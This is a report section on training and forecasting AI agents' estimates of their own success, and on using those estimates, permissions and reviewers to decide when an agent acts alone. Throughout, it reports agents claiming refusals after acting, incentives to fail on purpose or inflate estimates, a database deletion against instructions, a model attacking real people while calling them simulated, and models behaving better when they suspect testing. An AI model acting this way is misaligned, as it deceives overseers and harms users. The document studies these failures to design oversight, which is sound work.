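In a test of abstention, the tasks an agent should do need to be as hard as those it should decline, and to look similar. The 12 models Aggarwal tested declined none of 864 answerable questions about the panels and got 99.9% of them right, so they could clearly read the panels. But these questions only asked things like whether an indicator was above 42.6. The word "will" also appeared in every unpredictable question and in none of the answerable ones, so an agent could have scored perfectly by declining whenever it saw that word.

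Testers should count refusals, requests for clarification, searches and unreadable responses separately, since only some of these are useful. They should also check the record of what the agent did, because in 2.6% of the runs where agents should have abstained, they took the action and then said they had refused.

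## Improving the estimate by training or from the agent's record

Training an agent to give more accurate estimates, or fitting a statistical model to the record of its steps, gives better forecasts of its success than simply asking it. Much of the gain comes from recognising which tasks are hard, and less from noticing that a particular attempt is going wrong. Both methods forecast only success, and neither trains an agent to estimate its influence.

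### Training an agent on its own results

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, to predict its success at every step of a task. The model acted in three text-based simulations: household chores (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop).

In live training, the agent makes six attempts at the same task. At each step it picks an action and then states, from 0 to 100, how likely the attempt is to end in success. Once an attempt is over, its result becomes the label for every step in it: 1 for success and 0 for failure. Nobody has to judge whether individual actions were good, which would be hard because a task often has several valid solutions. Each estimate then earns a reward based on the Brier score:

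reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the estimate as a fraction and Y is the label. The training algorithm compares each step's reward, and each attempt's success, with the average for the six attempts. It then adjusts the model to make better-scoring outputs more likely.

The Brier score favours honest probabilities, as mentioned earlier, and the proof is short. Call the agent's true probability of success p. The label is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the expected reward is:

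p × [1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − c²]

Multiplying this out and collecting terms gives:

expected reward = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The estimate c appears only in the squared term at the end, which is zero when c equals p. Any other estimate lowers the expected reward. An agent with a 20% chance of success expects a reward of 0.84 if it estimates 20%, 0.75 if it estimates 50% and 0.48 if it estimates 80%.

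Squaring the distance between estimate and result is essential. If the reward were 1 minus the plain distance, the same agent would expect 0.68 for saying 20% and 0.80 for saying 0%, so it would do best to report a more extreme estimate than it believes.

The proof treats the agent's chance of success, p, as fixed, but an agent can lower it. An honest agent expects a reward of 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 when p is 50% and 1 when p is zero, so it could get a higher reward by failing on purpose and predicting failure. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that models trained to answer questions can learn to fail on purpose selectively when the reward allows it. Adding a point for a correct answer and giving the Brier term a weight k of at most 1 removes this incentive. Leaving out constants, an honest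 agent then expects p − k × p(1 − p), which always rises with p. Hathidara's simplest live version gives success and the Brier term equal weight, which is just within this limit, and the agent's success rate hardly changed. The proof also assumes that the agent gains nothing else from its estimate, which is false if a high estimate gets it more autonomy.

### What the training improved

Hathidara first trained the model offline on steps recorded from the untrained agent. The table gives the model's AUROC for distinguishing steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones, on recordings not used in training.

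| Environment | Untrained estimate | Trained estimate | Step number and output length alone | Trained estimate after adjusting for these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Training improved the estimates from near chance to clearly useful. The 10% of steps with the highest estimates were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to belong to a successful attempt. But in two of the three environments, a forecast that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better than the trained estimate. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a late step usually belongs to a failure. Training added some information beyond step number and output length, as the last column shows. The WebShop figures are the most impressive but the least certain, because the test data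 contained only about 20 successes.

The exact form of the reward made little difference to these rankings. On WebShop, six rewards, including the plain distance that encourages exaggeration, gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88. Training on the task alone gave 0.56. The honesty proof therefore explains why a Brier reward should bring estimates to the right level, but not why training improved their order.

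Hathidara then trained the agent live on ALFWorld, using four variants of the reward, and tested it on 128 new tasks. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara points out that much of this drop came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average estimate fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Always forecasting that success rate would have given a Brier score of roughly 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the four trained agents.

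The estimates improved modestly on early steps. Over the first three steps of each attempt, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest estimates, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. An agent trained only to write its estimate in the right format showed no such gain.

None of the four variants used the Brier reward alone. The simplest added a small bonus for estimates near 50%, to keep them from collapsing to 0% or 100%. With this bonus, an agent whose chance of success is p maximizes its expected reward by estimating (p + 0.2) / 1.4 instead of p, so an agent with a 5% chance does best by estimating 18%. This probably explains most of the overconfidence that remained in the agent trained with this variant, whose average estimate was 16%.

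### Task difficulty, progress and foresight

An estimate can separate successes from failures because it reflects how hard the task is, how far the attempt has gone, or whether this attempt is going well. Only the last is foresight about the attempt itself.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. An agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. If a forecaster gives every attempt the success rate for its task, the AUROC across all 20 attempts is 0.90, although the forecasts are not based on what the agent did during each attempt. Within either task, the AUROC is 0.5 because all ten attempts get the same forecast.

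Hathidara uses four comparisons to distinguish between these explanations. The results are from live training on ALFWorld and cover the first three steps, except for the last row, which covers all steps.

| Steps compared | What can raise the AUROC | Untrained | Four trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any success with any failure | Difficulty, progress, foresight | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Different tasks, using each task's average estimate | Difficulty | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
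| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Progress, foresight | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Same task and same step number | Foresight | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

After training, the agents were better at recognising which tasks they would fail, though the improvement was statistically significant for only one of the four. There is no clear evidence that they became better at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail. This second comparison is less precise because it can use only tasks with both successes and failures, and only 7 to 13 such tasks were available for comparing an agent before and after training.

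Training also helped the agent recognise hard tasks sooner. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, the AUROC across all tasks rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In a separate check of 64 tasks, where the untrained agent always chose its most likely output, its first-step estimate was exactly 50% every time.

The TextWorld results give weak evidence of foresight. After live training, the AUROC within tasks rose by 0.07 over the first three steps (interval 0.01 to 0.13), counting only tasks that could be compared before and after. But across all usable tasks, the AUROC was close to chance, at 0.48 before training, 0.51 after it, and 0.52 for an agent trained only on format.

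These results come from small models and a single training run for each live variant, so another run might rank the variants differently. A 14-billion-parameter version improved from 0.70 to 0.73 on ALFWorld, but the interval for the change includes zero. On live WebShop tasks, the agent succeeded only about 1% of the time, too rarely to test its estimates. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) provides some support for the general approach. It also trains on the gap between an agent's forecast and the result, and reports better performance and calibration, including on a personal-assistant task with several turns.

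### Forecasting from the agent's record

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* describes Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a method from Salesforce that leaves the agent unchanged. A language model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that it writes. The method collects these probabilities over a complete run and condenses them into 48 numbers:

| Kind of feature | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
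| Changes between steps | 19 | Largest drop in average probability from one step to the next |
| First and last steps | 14 | Average probability in the last step |
| Steadiness | 10 | How much the probabilities vary within a step |
| Length | 5 | Number of steps |

The forecast is a weighted sum of these features, converted to a probability:

forecast = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b))

This method is Platt scaling with 48 inputs instead of one. The researchers fit the weights to runs with known outcomes. One version also penalises large weights so heavily that many or most become zero, which helps when there are only a few hundred runs. That version did slightly better than the full one on most benchmarks.

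The researchers tested the method on eight benchmarks, with at most 500 tasks from each. Another language model judged whether the answers were right, and its judgments matched those of human experts 90% to 95% of the time. For three of the benchmarks, the table compares the reduced version with asking the agent.

| Benchmark | Calibration error: asking | Calibration error: record | AUROC: asking | AUROC: record |
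|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The calibration gains overstate the record-based forecast's advantage, because the researchers fitted that forecast to past results but didn't adjust the agent's own estimates. Simple rescaling would also have improved those estimates. On GPQA, for example, rescaling the average word probability in the final step cut its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.14 without any of the other features. The AUROC gains are more meaningful because rescaling can't produce them, but the gain on HLE was only 0.03.

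Other researchers have confirmed that the record is more informative than the agent's own estimate. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to unfinished runs and tested it on two sets of web-browsing tasks. It had a higher AUROC than asking the agent in all eight comparisons. With GPT-5.2, the figures were 0.72 against 0.54 on one set and 0.74 against 0.57 on the other. The target was slightly different, because the forecasts had to identify steps that came after the run could no longer recover.

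Length again explains much of the result. With runs from seven benchmarks combined, the five length features alone had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.84 for all 48 features. The 0.84 is also higher than the reduced version's AUROC on any single benchmark (0.64 to 0.82), probably because telling easy benchmarks from hard ones raises the combined figure. The study does not compare repeated attempts at the same task, so it can't show how much foresight the features provide.

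### When the tasks change

A forecast fitted to one kind of task may rank runs well on another kind but be wrong about how often the agent succeeds. The figures in brackets are for a forecast fitted to the new tasks.

| Fitted to | Applied to | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA (questions needing several sources) | 0.07 (0.08) | 0.73 (0.73) |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.30 (0.10) | 0.63 (0.71) |
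| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | HLE | 0.50 (0.03) | 0.64 (0.64) |
| Seven other benchmarks | GAIA | 0.12 (0.14) | 0.65 (0.69) |

Moving from MMLU-Pro to HLE left the AUROC unchanged but made the calibration error about 16 times as large. The agent presumably succeeded much less often on HLE, and the forecast included no information about that drop. A company could keep the forecast's ranking and correct its overall level with a small sample of results from the new tasks. That correction would not be enough for the move from SimpleQA to GPQA, because the ranking got worse too.

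Hathidara did not test how accurate a trained agent's estimates are in a new environment. The TextWorld experiment repeated the training in that environment, so it shows only that the method also works there.

### Spotting a failing attempt

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested record-based forecasts on large collections of repeated attempts. Early in a run, the forecasts distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. In some collections, the forecasts improved later in the run. For three older Llama models, the AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Failures were harder to predict in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.66 between capability and AUROC across 17 models. This is discouraging because developers are most likely to give long unsupervised tasks to capable models.

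Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then simulated an agent working within a fixed computing budget. On one set of tasks, stopping unpromising attempts early helped only when the AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Starting with the tasks most likely to succeed relative to the computing needed solved up to about 3.5 times as many tasks as taking them in turn. The simulation somewhat favoured this strategy because each task's average computing use was given in advance. Still, the result suggests that recognising hard tasks is valuable even without predicting how individual attempts will turn out.

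Other methods do find differences between attempts. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports that simple classifiers, fitted separately to each task, can tell successful attempts from failed ones on three benchmarks and with three models. A more general version needs only a few labelled attempts at a task, and cut the computation for one kind of agent training by up to 47.3%. Training routinely produces repeated attempts at the same task, but a support agent rarely gets the same ticket twice. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) trains its forecast on pairs of successful and failed runs matched for difficulty and progress, so it can't succeed by learning either. More developers could use this design to train forecasts for foresight from the start.

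### Choosing a method

| | Training the agent | Forecasting from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 8 hours on one graphics processor for a 7-billion-parameter agent | Less than a second to fit, a few milliseconds per run |
| Data | 2,880 live attempts, drawn from 45 tasks | A few hundred runs with known results |
| Access | Ability to train the model | Word probabilities, or only the visible log |
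| Timing | An estimate at every step | Designed for finished runs, but adaptable to unfinished ones |
| New tasks | Not tested without retraining | Ranking often holds up better than calibration |

For most companies, the agent's record is the better place to start. They usually can't train the leading commercial models on this kind of reward, but once they know how past runs turned out, fitting a simple model to those runs costs almost nothing.

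Holistic Trajectory Calibration needs word probabilities, which Claude, for example, does not provide. Pan and colleagues therefore also tried 31 features from the visible log, such as repeated actions, loops and error messages. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, these features gave AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.77 on the two sets of tasks, compared with 0.65 and 0.69 for asking the agent for its own estimate.

Companies that run open models can improve the estimate further by reading the model's internal activity. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) compared several forecasts for three small models on three kinds of coding task. The best forecast from internal activity had a higher AUROC than Holistic Trajectory Calibration in all nine combinations of model and task, though they chose between two such forecasts after seeing the results, which slightly exaggerates the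 advantage.

Training can also make an agent's record unreliable for forecasting its success. Before Hathidara's offline training on WebShop, the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities predicted success with an AUROC of 0.81. After training, the AUROC fell to 0.43 because the model had become most certain on steps that failed. Forecasts that rely on an agent's word probabilities therefore need refitting after the agent is trained to report better.

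### Labels for estimates of influence

Both methods learn from attempts in which the agent acted, so their labels contain no information about what would have happened if it had not. To train estimates of influence, a developer would also need results under a baseline. In a simulation, the agent could first answer the two frequency questions. The developer would then save the state, continue from it three times with the action and three times with waiting, and apply the Brier reward to each answer using the three results for that option.

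With real tickets, a coin flip after the agent has answered would decide which of its two answers can be compared with a result. A forecast based on the agent's record would need the same two sets of results. It could use only features available before the action, because runs in which the agent waited contain no action to analyse.

Learning only to recognise hard tasks would not improve an agent's estimate of its influence, because difficulty affects both answers and mostly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Unfortunately, small errors about influence barely affect the Brier reward, just as they barely affect the score. If the support agent answered 77.5% to both questions, instead of the true 80% and 75%, it would lose only about 0.0006 of expected reward on each answer.

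Training should therefore start with tasks where influence is large and varied. If the true figures are 85% and 5%, an agent that answers 45% to both loses 0.16 on each answer, about 250 times as much as before. The simulated chart described earlier could easily supply such cases, with the developer setting the labels. An agent trained on the chart would then need a different test, because a good score on the chart might show only that it had learned that task.

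## Using the estimate to decide when an agent may act alone

An agent's estimate of whether it will succeed can help a company decide which tasks a person should check, but most agents would need much better estimates before it made sense to let them do high-stakes work alone. Influence also matters because an action with large or irreversible effects may need approval even when the agent is very likely to succeed. Two leading coding products instead combine fixed permissions with a second AI model that reviews risky actions.

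### Setting the threshold

Suppose a failure costs L, asking a person costs H, and the person always prevents the failure. If the agent's chance of success is p, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. This is lower than H when:

p > 1 − H/L

If a failure costs $100 and asking costs $5, the agent should act alone only when its chance of success is above 95%. If a failure costs $1,000, the threshold rises to 99.5%. If a failure costs less than $5, the agent should always act alone, because asking would cost more than the failure.

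The p in this formula is the real chance of success, so an overconfident agent can do a lot of damage even when the company has set the right threshold. Suppose an agent reports 96% on each of 1,000 tasks but succeeds on only 70% of them:

| | Cost implied by the agent's reports | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Act alone every time | $4,000 | $30,000 |

The gate lets every task through, apparently saving $1,000, and the company ends up $25,000 worse off than if the agent had always asked.

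Correcting every 96% estimate to 70% would avoid the loss, but the gate would then send every task to a person. To act alone on any task, the agent needs good discrimination as well as calibration.

People also miss things. If the person catches only a share d of the failures, the threshold becomes:

p > 1 − H / (d × L)

When d is 50%, the threshold in the example falls from 95% to 90%. It falls because asking is less worthwhile, not because the agent is safer, so the company would probably do better to find a more careful reviewer than to accept more failures.

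### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows how much autonomy a signal can support. Coverage is the share of tasks the agent does alone, and risk is the share of those tasks that it fails. To draw the curve, a tester sorts past tasks by the agent's confidence, highest first, and calculates the failure rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The curve starts low and rises to the agent's overall failure rate at full coverage if the signal is useful, and is roughly flat if it is not.

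Hathidara uses these curves to compare trained and untrained agents. The same study also gives a simpler summary, the success rate if the agent attempts only the half of its tasks it was most confident about early on.

A weak signal improves the success rate much less than a company might hope. In the programming study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of tasks, and its estimates before starting had an AUROC of 0.62. Suppose its confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for successes and one for failures. An AUROC of 0.62 puts their centres only 0.43 standard deviations apart. The cut-off that admits the most confident quarter of tasks then admits 34% of the successes and 20% of the failures:

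success rate = (0.35 × 0.34) / (0.35 × 0.34 + 0.65 × 0.20) ≈ 48%

The table gives the same calculation for other levels of coverage, and for a much better signal.

| Share of tasks done alone | Success rate, AUROC 0.62 | Success rate, AUROC 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35% | 35% |
| 50% | 43% | 59% |
| 25% | 48% | 77% |
| 10% | 53% | 89% |
| 1% | 63% | 98% |

If each failure costs $100, letting the agent act alone on the quarter of tasks it is most confident about would cost about $52 a task, compared with $5 a task for asking. Real confidence scores won't follow bell curves exactly, particularly in the last row, but no plausible distribution would make the weaker signal good enough for a 95% threshold.

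These success rates are averages over all the tasks the gate admits, but the threshold applies to each task. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99.5% of its most confident quarter of tasks and 94.5% of the next quarter. The average is 97%, which is above 95%, but a person should still check the second quarter because those tasks cost $5.50 each when the agent acts alone. A tester should therefore look at the success rate in a narrow band just above the proposed cut-off.

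If the 95% threshold were applied to each task, the agent could act alone on practically none of them with an AUROC of 0.62, and on only about 1.6% with an AUROC of 0.85. Raising the agent's success rate would help much more. If the agent succeeded on 94% of tasks and its AUROC were still 0.62, it could act alone on about 40% of them. Even then, the average cost per task would fall only about 9%, from $5 when always asking to $4.53.

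### Why the gate needs influence as well

Predicted success leaves out whether the action was worth taking and how much harm it could do. The support agent from earlier sections might face these four choices, with made-up figures and the same $5 cost of asking:

| Action | Predicted success | Influence on that outcome | If it goes wrong | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a link to the help page | 80% | +2 points | Customer wastes a minute | Act alone |
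| Remind a customer who was about to reply | 97% | 0 points | Customer is mildly annoyed | Do nothing |
| Correct a delivery address | 97% | +60 points | $100 to resend the parcel | Act alone |
| Delete an old account | 99% | +99 points | Records are lost for good | Ask first |

A gate that used only predicted success, with a threshold of 95%, would get three of these cases wrong. It would block the harmless link and let the agent send the pointless reminder and delete the account.

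Requiring approval for the deletion is much simpler than raising the threshold. If losing a customer database costs $1 million and asking still costs $5, the chance of losing it has to be below 5 in a million for the agent to act alone. An agent that reports whole percentages can't express such a number, and the company could hardly check it. As a rule of thumb, n tasks without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the company would need 600,000 deletions without a failure to confirm a rate that low.

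Rabanser and colleagues take a similar view of severe failures. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint, allowing no decline, because an average could hide the catastrophes of an agent that causes them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves well. One of their examples is an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

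The company should decide which actions are dangerous, since the agent may be wrong about that too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

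An agent can underestimate the harm an action would do, or may predict serious harm and act anyway. The safest rule is to let the agent's estimate add a check but never remove one. The gate should block a seemingly routine action if the agent predicts that it could do serious damage, and a person should still have to approve an account deletion even if the agent predicts that it would be harmless.

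### When agents stop and when users step in

The best public data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. It includes a sample of 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. These were the most common reasons why the agent stopped of its own accord:

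| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these stops concern the user's preferences or missing information. A gate based on predicted success might miss many of them, because an agent can be sure that either of two designs will work and still not know which one the user wants.

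On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. That suggests it has some sense of when it needs help. But Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Judging whether it stopped at the right moments requires knowing what would have happened if it had carried on, not just how many questions it asked.

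Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience, but they also interrupted it more. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of the change may also have occurred because people who dislike giving agents freedom stopped using the product before reaching 750 sessions.

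The same study covered 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions, often without being able to see the wider system, but they suggest that requiring approval for every irreversible action would be affordable. An agent that took 1,000 actions would need approval about eight times, at a cost of $40 in the earlier example.

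### Who should check the action

Human approval is less reliable than it sounds when people have to give it repeatedly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers used the agent for coding, and researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

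An automated reviewer blocked 89.0% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that it allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than most developers, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But the gap between the reviewer and the testers is too large for these problems to explain all of it.

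With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of failures, the threshold in the $100 example drops from 95% to 63%. An agent at that threshold would cost $37 a task, which few companies would accept, so they need a better check. Asking for approval less often may help, because people seem to pay more attention to requests that are rare and substantial. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of its individual requests.

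Anthropic has since made the automated reviewer, called auto mode, the default on most Claude Code plans. It checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic designed it never to approve some of these, such as sending private code to an outside service. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

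OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can reach. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

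Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent optimised to finish a task is under pressure to treat a request for approval as an obstacle, while a separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead. This reason for using a separate agent applies directly to self-estimates. Neither company's description of its reviewer mentions the acting agent's prediction of success.

The reviewer also seems to provide a much stronger signal than the agent's own estimate. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial examples in which an agent went too far, such as by weakening security settings, and approved 99.1% of real requests. In the bell-curve model above, a gate based on an estimate with an AUROC of 0.62 would have to stop about 80% of successes to stop 90% of failures. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a dangerous command is usually easier to recognise than a subtle programming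 error.

Reviewers can also fail. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study would still have gone through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's results. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Trębacz and colleagues also say that auto-review doesn't guarantee security or protect against a model that hides its intentions.

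Fixed permissions avoid that problem because they don't depend on anyone's judgment at the time. But people loosen them when they get in the way. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without approval. For nearly all of them, the rule allowed every command or was broad enough to have much the same effect. Where tests exist, they are better still because they check the work itself, but there is no test for whether a customer will regret a refund.

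Each check therefore suits different actions:

| Type of action | Main check | Use of the agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files or making drafts in a sandbox | Fixed permissions | Deciding when to ask for help |
| Writing code that others will use | Tests before release | Choosing which changes need closer review |
| Sending emails or small refunds | Separate reviewer and random audits | Adding a stop when the estimate is low |
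| Deleting records or changing access rights | Human approval | Warning the person about possible harm |

### When autonomy depends on the number

An agent's estimate may become less honest once a high number lets it act alone. Under the Brier reward described earlier, an agent whose true chance of success is p loses (c − p)² on average by reporting c. If its true chance is 60% and the gate requires 80%, the cost of exaggerating is:

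(0.80 − 0.60)² = 0.04

Any benefit from acting alone that is worth more than 0.04 gives the agent an incentive to exaggerate its chance of success. Suppose the benefit is 0.05, perhaps because the agent finishes more tasks when it doesn't have to wait. It then gains by reporting 80% on every task where its true chance of success is between about 58% and 80%. If its true chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the share of tasks it does alone rises from 20% to 42%, and the failure rate on those tasks rises from 10% to 21%.

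An agent can come to exaggerate its estimates without intending to. Suppose a developer compares two equally skilled versions of an agent, one of which reports estimates 20 points higher. That version passes the gate for acting alone more often, so it interrupts people less and finishes more work. If the developer keeps it because it seems more productive, they have selected for exaggeration without noticing.

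Making the Brier penalty larger is risky, because an agent rewarded too heavily for accurate predictions can gain by failing on purpose. It is better to remove the agent's incentive to act alone when it shouldn't. During training, the developer could penalize the agent by L when it acts alone and fails, and by H when it asks. The agent would then gain from acting alone only when its true chance of success was above 1 − H/L, which is when the company would want it to act alone.

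Companies that can't retrain their agent can still look for exaggeration. One sign is a cluster of estimates just above the threshold with few just below it. Another is a rise in the average estimate after the gate takes effect, with no rise in the success rate. They could also give a fresh copy of the model the same task, tell it that nothing depends on its estimate, and compare the two estimates. An experiment could test the prediction by giving agents identical tasks and varying only whether a high estimate lets the agent act alone.

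### Tasks unlike those in the trial

A gate can also fail because the work changes while the agent's estimates stay the same. Suppose an agent reports 96% on every task, but succeeds on 97% of familiar tasks and only 60% of unfamiliar ones.

| Share of unfamiliar tasks | Success rate | Cost per task when acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, during the trial | 96.3% | $3.74 |
| 20%, after the company launches a new product | 89.6% | $10.40 |

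The agent would have passed the trial honestly, with an almost exact estimate, and its later reports would not reveal the problem. The forecasts based on agents' records had a similar problem when applied to harder questions.

The company therefore needs to decide which tasks the trial covered and send all others to a person. The support agent's trial might have covered only certain products, languages and types of request. A simple rule that checks these is better than asking the agent whether a task is familiar, because an agent that misses what makes a task different will probably give its usual estimate.

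### Models that suspect they are being tested

A trial can mislead if the agent recognises it as a trial and behaves differently once it ends. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can suspect this without acting on it, but 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the same work, reports that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether they were monitored.

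*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined records of Mythos 5.2's behaviour in audits, using tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the records, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed. The 43% could include many cases in which the model was only slightly more careful.

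A small experiment suggests the changes can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to do so. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this result comes from a single type of task.

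A company that had seen only the runs with the extra line would have expected about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without it. The effect was weaker in older models. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights September 25* describes an experiment in which removing signs of test awareness from models' reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%.

None of these experiments asked models to estimate their own success or influence. Suspicion could make a model's estimates more cautious or more flattering, or leave them unchanged while its behaviour got worse. In each case, a threshold that worked in the trial might be wrong in ordinary use.

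More realistic trials should help, but the company also needs evidence from real work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and permission that has to be renewed. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than expected. Auditors should therefore check what happened to the customer's account or order rather than rely on the agent's description of its work.

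An agent's suspicion that it is being tested shouldn't excuse bad behaviour either. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that it was in one.

### A procedure for granting autonomy

A company that wants to use an agent's estimates could proceed in this order:

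1. **Sort the actions.** List what the agent may do freely, what needs approval and what it may never do. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its access as if it were an untrusted computer account. Software outside the agent should enforce the list, so that the agent can't waive it.

2. **Run a trial without authority.** For each task, have the agent estimate how likely the outcome is if it acts and if it doesn't, and only then propose an action. A person makes every decision, and the agent's numbers have no effect on what it may do. Record whether each proposal was right, including the ones the person rejected. On low-risk tasks, decide at random whether to carry out the proposal, so that the company can also measure influence.

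3. **Set the threshold.** Work out L, H and the share of failures a reviewer catches. Use part of the trial to correct the agent's estimates and the rest to draw a risk-coverage curve. To show that an agent beats a 95% threshold when its true success rate is 97%, the company needs about 630 tasks from above the cut-off for an 80% chance of a clear result. If no band of tasks passes, the agent should keep asking.

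4. **Grant autonomy for one type of action at a time.** Start with actions that are common, cheap and easy to undo, and keep the separate reviewer in place. The agent should leave out any action that its own two estimates suggest would make no useful difference.

5. **Audit at random.** A separate system should choose the tasks after the agent has finished them, so that the agent can't tell which ones people will check. Suppose the agent does 100 tasks a day alone and people audit five. A fall in its success rate from 97% to 70% should be obvious within about a week. A fall to 93% would take about 150 audits, or a month, to detect four times in five. A company that can't wait that long needs to audit more.

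6. **Withdraw autonomy under conditions set in advance.** One serious unauthorised action should be enough. So should an audited failure rate clearly above the limit, estimates that bunch just above the threshold, or a marked change in the kinds of task coming in. A new model, new instructions or new tools should also send the agent back to the trial.
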